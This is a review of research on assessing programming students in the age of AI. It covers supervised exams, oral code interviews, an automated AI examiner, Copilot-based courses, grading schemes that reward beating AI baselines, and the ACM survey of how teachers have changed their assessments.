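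Two courses at Illinois provide some evidence that frequent testing improves learning. A mechanics course replaced two long midterms with five 50-minute exams, each followed by a second chance the next week. On the same final exam as the year before, the number of Ds and Fs fell by more than half and the number of As doubled. A programming languages course also had fewer failures after moving its midterms to the centre and having students rewrite random parts of four assignments there. Both courses changed several things at once, and the comparisons were between different years' students, so the gains cannot be credited to frequent testing alone.

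Frequent tests can also lead students to withdraw. Bridson and Fleming (2021), in *Frequent, Timed Coding Tests for Training and Assessment*, found that such tests in a web development course were considerably better than homework for measuring skill and identifying struggling students early. But withdrawals rose sharply mid-semester, disproportionately among students from underrepresented groups. The teachers found it much harder to help struggling students catch up than to identify them.

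### What a timed exam leaves out

A 50-minute exam is too short for a student to design a large program, work with the design for a month and discover why it was a mistake. An exam also shows little about how well a student works in a team or finds a fault in thousands of lines of someone else's code. A course grade based only on short exams therefore misses part of what it is supposed to measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. The grade also reflects things the course did not mean to measure, such as nerves and typing speed.

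Shorter tests may make students less anxious, as they did at San Diego, but they can make typing speed matter more. The Auckland functions averaged 390 characters, which take about four minutes to type at 100 characters a minute and two minutes at 200. That two-minute difference is a fifth of a ten-minute test but only 4% of a 50-minute exam.

Holding exams on computers with real programming tools answers part of the objection, because students can run and repair a faulty program. *Evaluating Micro Parsons Problems as Exam Questions* (2024) describes supervised exams in a Python course with over 400 students, who had to write, fix, trace and explain code and put jumbled lines in order. Such exams can test debugging on a small scale, but they cannot replace a project.

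Another objection is that exams add little to what teachers already know. *Turns Out Our Exams Were Pointless So We Changed Our Assessment Strategy* describes an introductory programming course with about 700 students a semester, where two exams made up 40% of the grade but weekly reviews were already meant to identify struggling students. If the reviews and exams identify the same students, the exams are mostly a burden. But this argument holds only if students do the weekly work themselves. At Purdue, the students whose homework looked most like AI output did worst in the exams, so the exams gave teachers information that the homework marks did not.

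There is little evidence on how well exam marks predict later programming. The Illinois studies measured success by the final exam in the same course, and White notes that Texas A&M has no process for following these classes through later courses. A department could compare CS1 exam marks with CS2 results, but students who fail CS1 do not reach CS2. Leaving them out narrows the range of marks and would probably make the exam look less predictive than it is. Without such evidence, an exam mark is a better indication that a student can write small programs alone than of how they will do in a job.

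### Retakes and a separate pass mark

Moving marks from homework to exams does not ensure that everyone who passes can program. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) describes a CS2 course that raised the supervised share of the grade from 35% to 55% and cut programming assignments from 45% to 25%. If the pass mark were 50%, a student with full marks on the unsupervised work would need only about 9% of the supervised marks to pass. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025) describes a CS1 course in which students who did well enough on weekly tasks could earn the top grade with minimal marks in the final exam.

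Setting a separate pass mark for the supervised part prevents this, but AI-written homework can still give a high grade to a student who barely passes that part, as in the earlier 40/60 example. The Norwegian Python course also avoids that problem by requiring more supervised tests for each higher grade.

The main argument for retakes is that a strict threshold makes a bad day matter more. Suppose a student who knows the material has a 10% chance of failing each sitting, and a student who doesn't has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the sittings are independent, allowing one retake lowers the first student's chance of failing to 1% but raises the second's chance of passing to 36%.

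Requiring several tests corrects for this. If students must pass five tests, each with one retake, the prepared student passes all five about 95% of the time and the unprepared student less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that results are independent, but in practice they are less so, since a student who is ill for a month may fail several tests in a row. Retakes also need new questions, which are easier to produce if the course already has question generators.

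### Disability adjustments

Handwriting can be a barrier for a student with a motor impairment. Taking the exam on a computer can remove that barrier, but only if the exam software works with the student's own aids, such as a screen reader.

Illinois plans its exam rooms with accessibility specialists, and the rooms include wheelchair-accessible seats and seats with fewer distractions. It used to give students in the quieter seats noise-cancelling earmuffs, until some reported that hearing their own breathing made them more anxious. Those students can now choose headphones that play waves, rain or other background sounds. Full-time staff now process the letters that set out each student's adjustments, which a committee including student employees used to handle.

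Security rules can conflict with these efforts. Illinois no longer lets students return to a 50-minute exam after leaving to use the toilet, and such visits have fallen by more than 80%. Sosnowski and colleagues say this makes exams fairer, but a student with a bowel condition would need an exemption.

Extra time is harder to arrange when every exam has to fit the same slot. A student entitled to 50% more time needs 75 minutes for a 50-minute exam, so the centre has to reserve a second slot or run a separate session. In a course with weekly tests, staff have to do this every week.

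## Testing students on the code they submit

A supervised exam cannot include a program that takes three weeks to write. Some courses therefore keep such programs as homework, let students use any help they like, and base much of the grade on whether students can afterwards explain the code, predict what it will do, or change it. Even if a student copied the whole program from a chatbot, the mark depends on how well the student understands it, so nobody has to find out who wrote it.

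Even before chatbots, some students submitted working code that they had trouble explaining. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues, which found that roughly one in three beginners whose code had passed automated testing had trouble explaining how it worked.

### Questions about one short function

Suppose a student hands in this Python function for finding the second-largest number in a list:

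```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    largest = None
    second = None
    for n in numbers:
        if largest is None or n > largest:
            second = largest
            largest = n
        elif n != largest and (second is None or n > second):
            second = n
    return second
```

A teacher could ask about it in several ways.

| Question | Answer | Would a memorised summary be enough? |
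|---|---|---|
| What does the function do? | It goes through the list once and keeps the two largest different numbers | Yes |
| What does it return for [4, 9, 9, 7], and how does `second` change along the way? | It returns 7; `second` is 4 after the first 9 and becomes 7 at the end | No |
| Why does `second = largest` come before `largest = n`? | In the other order, both variables would hold the new number | Perhaps, if the summary covered that line |
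| Change the function so that repeated numbers count and the same list gives 9 | Delete `n != largest and` | No |

Asking students what a function does is useful at most as an opening question, because they can get a summary from a chatbot before class. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop for computing teachers, recommends having students change or extend the code on the spot, because they can rehearse an explanation. One teacher at the workshop described ten-minute oral exams in which students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds, while others spent the whole time searching their program for the relevant part.

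Specific questions also seem to separate students better than a general discussion. *Code Interviews* (Kannam, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on both approaches in a Python course at the University of Washington that typically has over 200 students. In a code interview, a student discusses code they submitted, by explaining or changing it. In the winter term, groups of three or four compared their solutions, and 76% of interviews earned the top mark, with the rest one level below. In the spring, assistants questioned students in pairs or alone, asking them to trace an input, find a bug in a faulty solution, or solve a problem nearly identical to the homework. Of those interviews, 30% earned the top mark, 63% the next one, and 7% the one below that.

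But good questions take time. The spring interviews went from three questions in five minutes to one, because the near-identical problem took all the available time.

### Written quizzes after each assignment

A written quiz can test the whole class at once. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (Chung, 2026) describes a course on evolutionary computation and deep learning at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan, with 13 graduate students and one undergraduate. The students could use AI for the programming assignments, but had to state on each file what percentage of the code AI had generated and whether they understood every part.

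Right after the deadline, students took a closed-book quiz in class. They might have to outline their algorithm, fill in missing lines, explain lines 40–50 or write down what a piece of code would print. Chung cut most assignments from 5% of the course grade to 2%. The first five were worth 10% in total, and the three quizzes on them 25%. A student who submitted perfect AI-written code without understanding it would therefore get 10 of those 35 points. The term project still counted for 28%, and the published weights include no quiz on it.

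Students' reported AI use had almost no correlation with their quiz marks (between −0.16 and 0.13) or with their course totals (0.11). Chung takes this as preliminary evidence that the quizzes reduce the risk of students letting AI do their thinking.

With 14 students, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even the strongest correlation between AI-like homework and exam marks at Purdue, −0.537, would barely have passed that threshold. Students also estimated their own AI use on forms their teacher would read, and Chung had no comparison class without AI. The result does not show that students learned as much as they would have by writing the code themselves. A better reason to use the quizzes is that 13 of the 14 students said in the survey that the quizzes had motivated them to read and understand the code.

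Quizzes work this way only if students take them under supervision. In *Fostering Comprehension in Introductory Programming through Code Reviews and Verbal Explanations* (Dillon, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), 32 students in a first Java course used ChatGPT on some assignments, reviewed the code in writing and recorded spoken explanations. Most students explained the code well, but someone making a recording at home can read from a script. A facilitator at the computing workshop had tried video submissions and found that students used AI to write what they said.

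### Weekly interviews in a CS1 course

Utah State University's CS1 course, whose exam scores held up after it allowed AI, interviewed all 96 students after every weekly assignment in autumn 2025. According to *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, each student had to meet an interviewer, usually one of 11 teaching assistants, for 15 minutes within 48 hours of the deadline. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark and the code for 30%.

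The instructor trained the assistants with mock interviews and gave them a script each week. For each task, students first described the problem and their solution in plain English with the code hidden. They then went through the code and ran it on set inputs.

Exam scores did not differ significantly from those of the two earlier semesters, but the published figures are consistent with a fall of up to about 3 points on the second exam, or a rise of up to about 5 on the first. This comparison is better than most because all three classes answered identical questions. However, the exams consisted of multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, many of them about tracing code, so they would not have revealed a decline in students' ability to write a program from scratch.

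Pasted text made up 68% of the characters students entered, up from 61% the year before, yet students spent about as long on the assignments and pressed about as many keys. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* suggests that students kept working on the code because they expected an interview. In the survey, 90% said the interviews had motivated them to understand the code better.

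Complaints were mostly about the interviewers. Of the 92 students who said what they disliked, 31 reported that some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others. Another 13 said interviews ran over time, and one described an interview that lasted an hour and 20 minutes. Students also objected to getting zero for the whole assignment if they missed the interview, a rule the course has since dropped.

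### What interviews cost in staff time

In a class of 300, one round of 15-minute interviews takes 75 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of ten assistants. Ten rounds in a term would take 750 hours in total.

These figures cover only the conversations. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which Ellis and colleagues had 21 staff give 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. The exams took about 180 hours. The conversations would have taken about 105 of those hours, which leaves 3.6 minutes of other work per exam. Adding 3.6 minutes to each 15-minute interview raises the 75 hours to 93.

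Some courses question students during existing class time. At Washington, Kannam and colleagues put three assistants in each weekly class of 30, so five-minute interviews with every student took the full 50 minutes. They consider this unsustainable unless assistants give up other duties. Some students also missed the practice problems that the interviews replaced. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) describes a first-semester course at the University of Hamburg with 500 to 700 students a year. Students program in pairs during two-hour labs and call a tutor when they finish a major exercise. The tutor questions them and rejects work they cannot adequately explain.

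Another way to save time is to interview only some of the class each week without telling students in advance who will be picked, as one teacher at the workshop does. Interviewing a random fifth of 300 students takes 15 hours a round. If students can be picked again after an interview, about 11% will never be interviewed in ten weeks (0.8¹⁰), but those who have been interviewed still need to be prepared for another.

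### An automated examiner for a whole class

Sarne and colleagues used an AI system to question students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In spring 2026 it examined all 247 students at least once, in 546 sittings over three exercises. Students could use AI to write their code. For the exam, they sat at a locked-down computer in a room with cameras but no staff, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions. The clock stopped while the system prepared each question.

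The system prepares a list of topics for each assignment, and staff remove the unfair ones, which came to about 15% in this course. A topic names a file, something to look at in it and a level of difficulty, but contains no question. For one topic, the examiner had to check whether the student's code would detect a failed call to `fork()`, which starts a new process.

During the exam, ordinary software selects a few topics, and an AI examiner picks one and writes a question about specific lines of the student's code. The examiner can also ask about a flaw it finds or what would happen with a different input. Because each question is based on the student's own program, students cannot learn the exact wording from a friend who has already taken the exam. Students who took the exam later did not score higher, even though topics recurred.

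One student's program had an empty signal handler, a function that runs when the program receives an interrupting message from the operating system. The examiner asked why the student had not printed the program's output there. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that printing inside a signal handler is unsafe, and scored 3 out of 5.

An answer scores 5 if it explains what the code does and why, 3 if it explains only what the code does, and 1 if it fails to explain the code or contradicts it. After a score of 4 or more the next question gets harder, and after 2.5 or less it gets easier. A second AI agent later rescores all the answers from the transcript, seeing only the lines of code that the examiner quoted. A fixed table converts the average score and question difficulty into a range of marks, and the agent chooses a mark within that range. The student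 with the empty handler averaged 4 over three questions, which gave a range of 90 to 96, and received 91.

A third agent marks the code without seeing the exam. The final mark is then

final mark = 0.75 × oral mark + 0.25 × code mark

With an oral mark of 91 and a code mark of 82, a student gets 89. (Sarne and colleagues call the exam oral because students defend their work in dialogue, although they type their answers.)

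AI use cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, so a round for 300 students would cost about $411. Building the system took about 80 hours, and a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running it over the term. A human examiner would have needed 146 hours for the same sittings.

### What the automated marks track

No human examiner marked the same students, so Sarne and colleagues compared the oral marks with other measures.

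| Measure | Correlation with the oral mark |
|---|---|
| AI system's mark for the same code (exercise 3) | −0.07 |
| Autograder's score for the same code (exercise 2) | 0.05 |
| Student's average grade across the degree (exercise 3) | 0.42 |
| Same student's oral mark on an earlier exercise | 0.31 |

The autograder scores on exercise 2 varied too little to correlate much with anything. Over 99% of the students examined on that exercise got 90 or more from the autograder, while their oral marks ranged from 15 to 93.

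The oral mark was not linked to code quality, which fits the idea that code is weak evidence about a student who may have had AI write it. The mark's link with degree grades suggests that it reflects something about the student, but not necessarily an understanding of the code. Someone who writes full, clear explanations will probably do well both in this exam and elsewhere in the degree. Longer answers earned higher marks, and allowing for length lowers the correlation with degree grades from 0.42 to 0.35.

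Nobody has yet tested whether the system gives the marks a competent human examiner would. That would require people to mark a sample of sittings without seeing the system's marks, which Sarne and colleagues plan to do. The course's two teaching assistants read samples of the marking and found it sound, but nobody measured their agreement. Students contested the oral mark in five cases, about 1% of the total, and staff upheld all five appeals. Few students appeal against a mark that is too high, so appeals reveal only some of the errors.

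The agent that marks code made a much more widespread mistake. In 148 of 216 reviews of exercise 3, it took off points for a fault in a file that course staff had supplied. The course gave every affected student 7 points back on the code mark.

### How far examiners agree

Sarne and colleagues used their marking agent to re-mark the transcripts of 50 sittings five times each, and the marks barely changed. The intraclass correlation was 0.978, where 1 means perfect agreement. The agent is consistent, but it could still be making the same errors each time.

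A second exam also brings different questions and different answers, and the two oral marks of the same student correlated at only 0.31. Human examiners did no better in the course run by Ellis and colleagues, where the figure was 0.34. At Bar-Ilan the two exams covered different exercises, and a student may have understood one better than the other. If the whole discrepancy were measurement error, the reliability of an average over *k* exams would be

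reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between two exams. With *r* at 0.313, two exams reach a reliability of 0.48, and it takes nine to reach 0.80, a level that test designers often ask for. A single short interview is therefore a weak basis for a large part of a grade, whoever conducts it.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people marked CS1 programs with the same rubric and showed almost no agreement. Challen and Zilles built an AI examiner for typed conversations and tried it in a course about AI that involved no coding. When they independently graded ten of its transcripts on a four-level scale, they agreed on six.

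The AI examiner was too generous. It gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, whereas another AI model that read the complete transcripts gave it to two. The examiner's follow-up questions sometimes supplied part of the answer, and it then gave the student credit for that part. A kind teaching assistant can easily do the same. At Washington, assistants could give a stuck student only one prompt, which at least limited the help.

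Agreement between AI models marking the same exam is reassuring only if they reach it independently. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) used three models to mark spoken exams in a product management course at New York University. The questions were about projects and business cases, not code. In the first class, all three models gave the same score in 29% of assessments before seeing each other's reasoning and in 74% afterwards. The instructor had marked more leniently than the stricter models but accepted most of their scores after seeing their evidence. Good arguments may have persuaded the instructor, but an instructor who has read them is no longer an independent check on the scores.

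### Accent, confidence and anxiety

Interviewers may judge students by how they speak as well as by what they say. A student who pauses to translate an answer into English may seem to understand less than a classmate who bluffs fluently. About 40% of the Washington students were English language learners, and assistants noticed that language made the interviews harder for some of them. A direct test for bias would have interviewers mark the same answers spoken in different accents or with different levels of confidence. Neither the Washington study nor the Utah one did this, so the size of any effect in those courses is unknown.

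Typing hides a student's accent and nervous voice, but fluent writers may still have an advantage. Bar-Ilan let students choose between Hebrew and English. On exercise 3, the 20 who chose English had a median oral mark of 82, compared with 88 for the others. The English group also had lower degree grades, and after allowing for this, the difference in oral marks could be due to chance. But with only 20 students in that group, the study could have missed a real disadvantage.

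Many students find oral exams stressful. In the first New York class, 83% of those surveyed found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. Students had called the examiner's voice, which was cloned from a professor's, aggressive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos replaced the voice and made the examiner ask several questions at once less often. In the next class, the figure was 63%. Some students with anxiety-related adjustments found the AI examiner less stressful than ordinary exams, but an international student described the difficulty of "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English".

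Interviewing students together calms some of them but makes individual marks harder to trust. One group at Washington said the interview felt "like a competition", because whoever answered first used up the good points. Another student admitted, "I pretend like I know what they are talking about" when in groups.

### Whether explaining code shows that a student could write it

A student can understand a program without being able to write it, just as people can follow a proof they could never have found. A teacher at the workshop described a student who had clearly let AI write the code but could answer every question about it. The teacher felt the grade should be lower but couldn't say why. Other participants replied that the grade depends on the rules, and that if the course allowed AI, a student who used it well deserves credit.

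That settles whether the student did anything wrong, but the next teacher also needs to know what the student can do. A good interview is relevant evidence if CS2 requires students to read and repair programs, but students who pass it may still be unprepared if they have to write programs from scratch. At Bar-Ilan, one student whose code showed strong signs of being written by AI scored 92 on the oral exam. The mark is good evidence that the student understood that program, but the student did not have to write a new one during the exam.

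Asking students to change their code comes closer to testing whether they can program. To make repeated numbers count in `second_largest`, a student has to find the condition that excludes them and know what will happen without it. That is part of programming, but the student still starts from code that works. Kannam and colleagues report that the near-identical problems at Washington gave teaching assistants their closest view of how students program, though students needed to change only a few small parts of their homework. In *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, one group of teachers could think of no reliable way to measure what students can do without AI, except supervising them for two hours.

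A department could measure how much its interviews miss by comparing each student's interview marks with their marks on a supervised exam that requires them to write new code. The Utah study instead compared exam averages between years, and its exams did not ask students to write programs. A department that promises its students can write code unaided therefore still needs to watch them do it.

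## Courses and degrees redesigned to allow AI

Watching students write code takes staff and rooms, so many teachers first tried to set homework that AI could not do. Others have since allowed AI and rebuilt a course, or a whole degree, around it. These redesigns have spread much faster than researchers have gathered evidence about what their students can do.

### Tasks meant to defeat AI

A chatbot can fail at a task because it lacks either an ability or some information. Chatbots used to lack the ability to handle pictures, but the picture question on the Tartu Java exam worked for only a year before ChatGPT earned most of the marks for it. Some teachers at the July 2026 workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* were still moving away from text, and two of them now ask for a diagram or a video. Another built a semester-long project around two closely linked parts of a program,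 having noticed that models handled these badly. Students had to break the problem up before AI was much help. This approach works only until a model, or an agent that plans its own steps, can break the problem up for them.

Local context and unusual specifications make an assignment harder for AI by relying on information it doesn't have. In *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, Overklift and Zaidman (2026) describe asking ChatGPT to solve an old exam from their first-year Java course at Delft University of Technology. Its program earned about 6.7 out of 10 on the teachers' rubric. It lost some marks by ignoring coding conventions that the class knew but the exam did not state. A student doing the same task at home could paste in the lecture slides along with the question.

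Ansari calls such obstacles friction, because they make an AI answer worse or harder to get but do not rule it out. Requiring students to use their own data, or material from last week's class, also counts as friction. Gonsalves, whom Ansari cites, is more hopeful and argues that tasks tied to a particular situation make assessment more resilient. That argument is based on what models could do in 2023, and Ansari thinks current tools can complete many such tasks. Of the 27 sources on assessment design in Ansari's review, only one concerned work that AI still did less well than people.

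One workshop participant said AI-resistant programming assignments were impossible. The facilitator thought they were possible but would last "perhaps a semester". Even for that long, the teacher has to test every task against the best system any student might pay for, because a task that defeats only the free chatbots favours students who can afford a better one.

Several participants thought a more durable aim was to set tasks that stay difficult after AI has done part of them. In one third-semester-level course, students get a large unstructured text, such as the CIA World Factbook, and decide what to compare and what story to tell. They then write their own tests. Students can also ask a chatbot to make those decisions, so the assignment may work better for teaching than for assessment.

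### An introductory course built around Copilot

CS1-LLM, the University of California San Diego course that teaches beginners with Copilot, has the best published results of any course designed this way. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports on a ten-week term with 556 students. Teachers introduced Copilot in the first week. They spent less time on writing code from scratch and more on reading it, testing it and splitting a large problem into functions.

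The grade depended much less on AI than the teaching did. Exams made up 55% of it, homework and labs 25%, projects 10%, and participation and reading quizzes the rest. Three of the four mid-term exams excluded Copilot, and the fourth allowed it for one question. The teachers had wanted more Copilot questions but had trouble with the logins. Roughly half the grade came from exam questions that students answered without AI.

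Vadaparty and colleagues conclude that students did about as well as earlier students in traditional courses, but they base this on a narrow comparison. They put seven questions from an older study by Simon and colleagues on the final exam and compared the results with that study's international averages. No earlier class at San Diego answered the same questions. The 535 students scored close to the average on six of the questions. On the seventh, which asked for the purpose of a loop in plain English, the 250 students with valid answers did 11% better.

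All seven questions are about reading code. The results show that beginners who learned with Copilot could trace a loop about as well as beginners elsewhere, although students at a large research university might have beaten the average anyway. The final exam also asked students to write four programs without Copilot, but Vadaparty and colleagues had no earlier results for comparison. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether students became worse at writing code without Copilot, the skill that the course had cut back.

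At the end of term, 25% of the students surveyed said they relied on Copilot too much, and 14% said it had got in the way of learning. One wrote that "Copilot did all the work for me" and that coding without it was now a struggle. Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that the exams made Copilot look like a crutch, and that many students wrongly believed professionals seldom use such tools. The students may also have been right about the effect on their learning, since people who had used ChatGPT in the Sydney experiment remembered less of their own programs.

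Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored 8.4 points lower on the exams than otherwise similar classmates. On the projects, where everyone could use Copilot, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Vadaparty and colleagues recommend such projects partly for this reason, but they also think project marks were bunched near the top, which would hide a gap in skill.

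### One course with exams and one without

Delft allows AI in its Java course, which has about 500 students. The weekly programming assignments are optional and carry no marks. Apart from a small bonus, the grade comes from exams at the end of the ten weeks, including a three-hour programming exam in a professional editor, with the course slides but no internet. Overklift and Zaidman can therefore encourage students to ask a chatbot for explanations without changing what the grade means.

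The teachers had trouble motivating new students, who wanted to know why they should learn to program at all. In 2025 the teachers added three demonstrations of ChatGPT's mistakes to the lectures, the last of which was marking the old exam. In the first, ChatGPT defined prime numbers correctly but misclassified the ninth number it was given. In the second, it wrote a Java method to decide whether two people in a database are the same. The method compiled and ran, but if another programmer later added a special kind of person, such as a student, person A could equal person B while B did not equal A.

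Some of these errors surprised the students, who agreed that finding them takes real knowledge. This is Overklift and Zaidman's impression from the lecture hall, and they measured nothing. Their demonstrations also have the same weakness as AI-resistant homework, because they used a model from August 2025 and a class that sees a newer one get full marks may draw the opposite lesson.

The University of Washington Bothell went much further in an introductory course on artificial intelligence, a computing course but not a programming course. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, describes the spring 2026 class of 46 students. In 2023, a midterm and a final made up 40% of the grade, and the syllabus did not mention AI. In 2026, there were no exams, and students had to use AI.

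| Part of the 2026 grade | Weight | How students did it |
|---|---|---|
| In-class exercises | 20% | In groups, with credit for handing them in |
| Weekly projects | 40% | At home, with AI |
| Team project | 40% | In groups of two or three, with AI |

One early assignment gave students a sentence in Morse code without gaps between the letters. They had to get an AI system to decode it without writing any code themselves, then submit every conversation and a reflection on how they had steered it. Students were allowed to use AI to write code throughout the course, but they had to write the reflections in their own voice. Pisan expected that a model could not do this kind of work for a student unnoticed. However, a model can imitate such work, and nobody watched the students write.

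Nothing in this grade shows what a student can do alone, and the students noticed. In the fourth week, Pisan asked them to design a fair grading policy for a course just like theirs, and most groups brought back exams. Four of the seven groups gave 60–70% of the grade to supervised or handwritten work. Pisan calls this the strongest challenge to the design but is not yet willing to adopt the students' approach in full.

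Some students also objected to Pisan's use of AI to write exercises and give feedback. One said it "felt like I was being taught by Claude". Earlier in the term, the class had endorsed a short bill of rights that required the instructor to personally solve any AI-generated assignment before setting it, and Pisan accepted the rule. The course never reached the part where students would have built a language model themselves, because the team projects took up the time. Pisan makes no claim about what students learned.

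The lack of exams in one course matters less if other courses in the degree have them. Pisan bans AI in introductory programming but allows Copilot for projects in data structures, where the exams are on paper.

### Marks only for beating the AI

In *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World*, Shrivastava (2026) proposes a way to mark open work without monitoring students. The teacher has AI systems do the assignment first and publishes how well they did. Students may use AI as much as they like, but they earn extra credit only if their program does something better than the AI systems' programs.

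Shrivastava's example is a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set of items. It never misses an item in the set, but sometimes wrongly reports one that isn't. Designers trade off memory, speed and the number of wrong reports, so no single program is best. The baseline is therefore a frontier, meaning all the AI programs that no other AI program matches or beats on every measure.

Suppose the teacher scores only compactness and speed, each from 0 to 10, and two AI programs make up the frontier. One scores 8 and 3, the other 5 and 6. On a graph, each program covers a rectangle from zero up to its two scores, and the two rectangles together cover an area of 39. A student's surplus is the area that the student's program adds.

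| Student's program | Compactness | Speed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 |

With more measures the area becomes a volume, but the idea is the same. The mark for this part of the assignment is

mark = *g* + *φ*(max(0, *s* − *η*))

Here *g* is the mark for the AI baseline, *s* is the surplus, *η* is a threshold, and *φ* is a rule, fixed in advance, for turning surplus into marks. With a threshold of 1, student A gets credit for a surplus of 3, and students B and C both get *g*.

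To build the baseline, the teacher chooses the models, prompts, tools and budget, records them all, and freezes the results before grading. The AI has to make repeated attempts, testing each program and using the feedback to write the next one, because students can do the same at home. If the baseline came from a single attempt, a student could beat it by leaving an agent running overnight and get credit for something the teacher could have done with the same tools.

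Some students can also pay for more attempts than the teacher made, and the threshold is meant to offset this advantage. To set it, the teacher tries to beat the frontier with AI alone before releasing the assignment, measures how far the frontier moves, and adds a margin for untested methods and timing noise. The final tests stay hidden, and every student gets the same number of trial runs, with only coarse feedback.

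Shrivastava proves that under these rules no program in the baseline earns more than *g*. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions and covers only the AI systems that the teacher accounted for. A stronger model released in week six could let everyone who uses it beat the frontier. This design therefore also goes out of date, and the teacher would have to rebuild the baseline at least every term, but the teacher can measure when the design has stopped working.

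A high surplus also shows that the program is good but doesn't show who had the idea. Shrivastava wants reports, experiments or oral checks alongside it. The proposal's treatment of prompts is attractive. A student who tells an AI system that the large-scale version is slow because it jumps around in memory, and asks for a layout that avoids this, already understands much of what the course teaches.

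This rule disadvantages beginners. Student C may have spent two weeks writing a first working filter, but gets the same surplus mark as a classmate who submits one of the AI's programs. Both pass if *g* is a passing grade, but most of a first-year class might fail if it isn't. Either way, the mark doesn't measure differences below the frontier, where beginners make their progress. Gemini got full marks on the Tartu programming tests, so no student could have beaten it.

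Shrivastava therefore aims the proposal at advanced courses and expects that introductory ones may still need short checks without AI. The first trial was planned for a course at Rice University in autumn 2026. If no student beats the frontier there, Shrivastava would take that as a reason to change the task or grade a higher-level skill.

### Secure and open assessment across a degree

Changing one course can cause problems in the next. Vadaparty and colleagues warn that students who have written less code from scratch may struggle if their CS2 teacher expects the skills taught in the old CS1. Workshop participants described departments in which some colleagues allowed AI freely and others made students separate their own work from the model's. The participants wanted a decision for the whole curriculum, but none of them expected one in time to help current students.

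The University of Sydney divides assessment into two lanes. Secure assessment, which can include live conversations as well as exams, is supervised to establish what students can do themselves. Open assessment permits AI. Ansari traces the idea from Sydney's original two-lane approach to the Sydney Assessment Framework, which formalized it. The university judges validity across the whole degree, so an open project doesn't have to measure unaided skill if a secure task elsewhere does.

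Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, also favours changing assessment over policing it. Shrivastava cites its guidance, including a 2024 document by Jason Lodge, as a warning against relying only on detectors, bans or supposedly AI-proof exams. According to Ansari, the agency values evidence of how students worked. But students working at home can reconstruct drafts and notes afterwards. Ansari treats such records as a way to support a supervised check, not replace it.

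The main practical reason to check skills at only a few points is that it saves time. Suppose a degree has 24 courses with ten assignments each. A 15-minute interview about every assignment would take 60 hours per student, or 18,000 hours for a year group of 300. Twelve interviews per student, spread over the degree, would take 900 hours in total. Teachers could then use the remaining assignments for practice and feedback, and stop investigating who wrote them.

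But each of the remaining checks then matters more, and one short interview is not very reliable. Based on the Bar-Ilan figures, it would take about nine interviews to reach the usual standard of reliability. A degree has room for nine, but combining them helps only if they test roughly the same skill. If one covers loops, another databases and a third operating systems, each conclusion still depends on a single interview.

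At least one secure check has to come early, so that a student who cannot write a loop finds out before CS2 rather than in the final year. Students also have to pass the secure tasks separately, because otherwise high marks for open work could make up for failing them.

Ansari's review, which covers all subjects, includes a study of a compulsory undergraduate course with 1,066 students over five years. When the course replaced a take-home exam that allowed AI with a supervised exam, the failure rate rose from between 2.1% and 5.7% to 18.4%, which suggests how much weak performance open assessment can hide. The content and the examiner stayed the same, but other things changed along with the format, and the study reports only an association.

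Curtis, a critic of the two-lane model, wants a third lane in which students may use AI within limits, for example to find errors but not to write functions. This would suit many programming exercises. Curtis would enforce the limits partly with detectors, alongside other evidence. Given how detectors perform on code, Ansari's argument is stronger when work is graded. A limit that nobody can check may still guide students who want to learn, but teachers cannot know which students kept to it.

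University policies seem to be moving in this direction, but few institutions have yet made such changes at scale. Of the 55 policy documents in Ansari's study, 31 promote more than one type of assessment, and 21 mention checking work orally or by looking at how students produced it.

### What teachers have changed, and what they have measured

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, surveyed programming teachers between May and October 2025. It received 763 responses, and 68% of respondents had changed their assessments because of AI (Gordon, Denny and colleagues, 2026, *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*).

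Only 459 people answered that question, so the 68% is about 312 teachers, or 41% of everyone who took the survey. Respondents were also told to think of the recent course that AI had influenced most, so a teacher who had changed one course out of four would count as having made changes. The figure is good evidence that many teachers have made changes, but it does not measure the share of courses that have changed.

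In all, 276 teachers described what they did.

| Change | Teachers who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| More in-person or supervised exams | 56 |
| Less weight on take-home assignments | 38 |
| Oral exams or explanations | 36 |
| Handwritten exams and assignments | 35 |
| Open-ended, real-world or group projects | 34 |
| Blocking AI or the internet | 26 |
| Checking submissions for AI use | 17 |
| Assignments that allow or require AI | 16 |

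Gordon and colleagues used Claude to sort the teachers' answers into groups, then removed the ones it had put in the wrong group. They did not report looking for answers it had missed, so the counts may be too low. Even so, far more teachers mentioned supervised exams than assignments designed for AI use. The teachers had also largely given up on "AI-proof" homework, which teachers in a 2023 study had still considered promising.

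The survey had no question about whether students learned more or less after the changes. When Gordon and colleagues invited teachers to share their methods, they got 33 usable forms, but judged that 19 had too little detail or were too preliminary to classify. Almost half of the teachers who answered a question about obstacles said they lacked examples of good practice.

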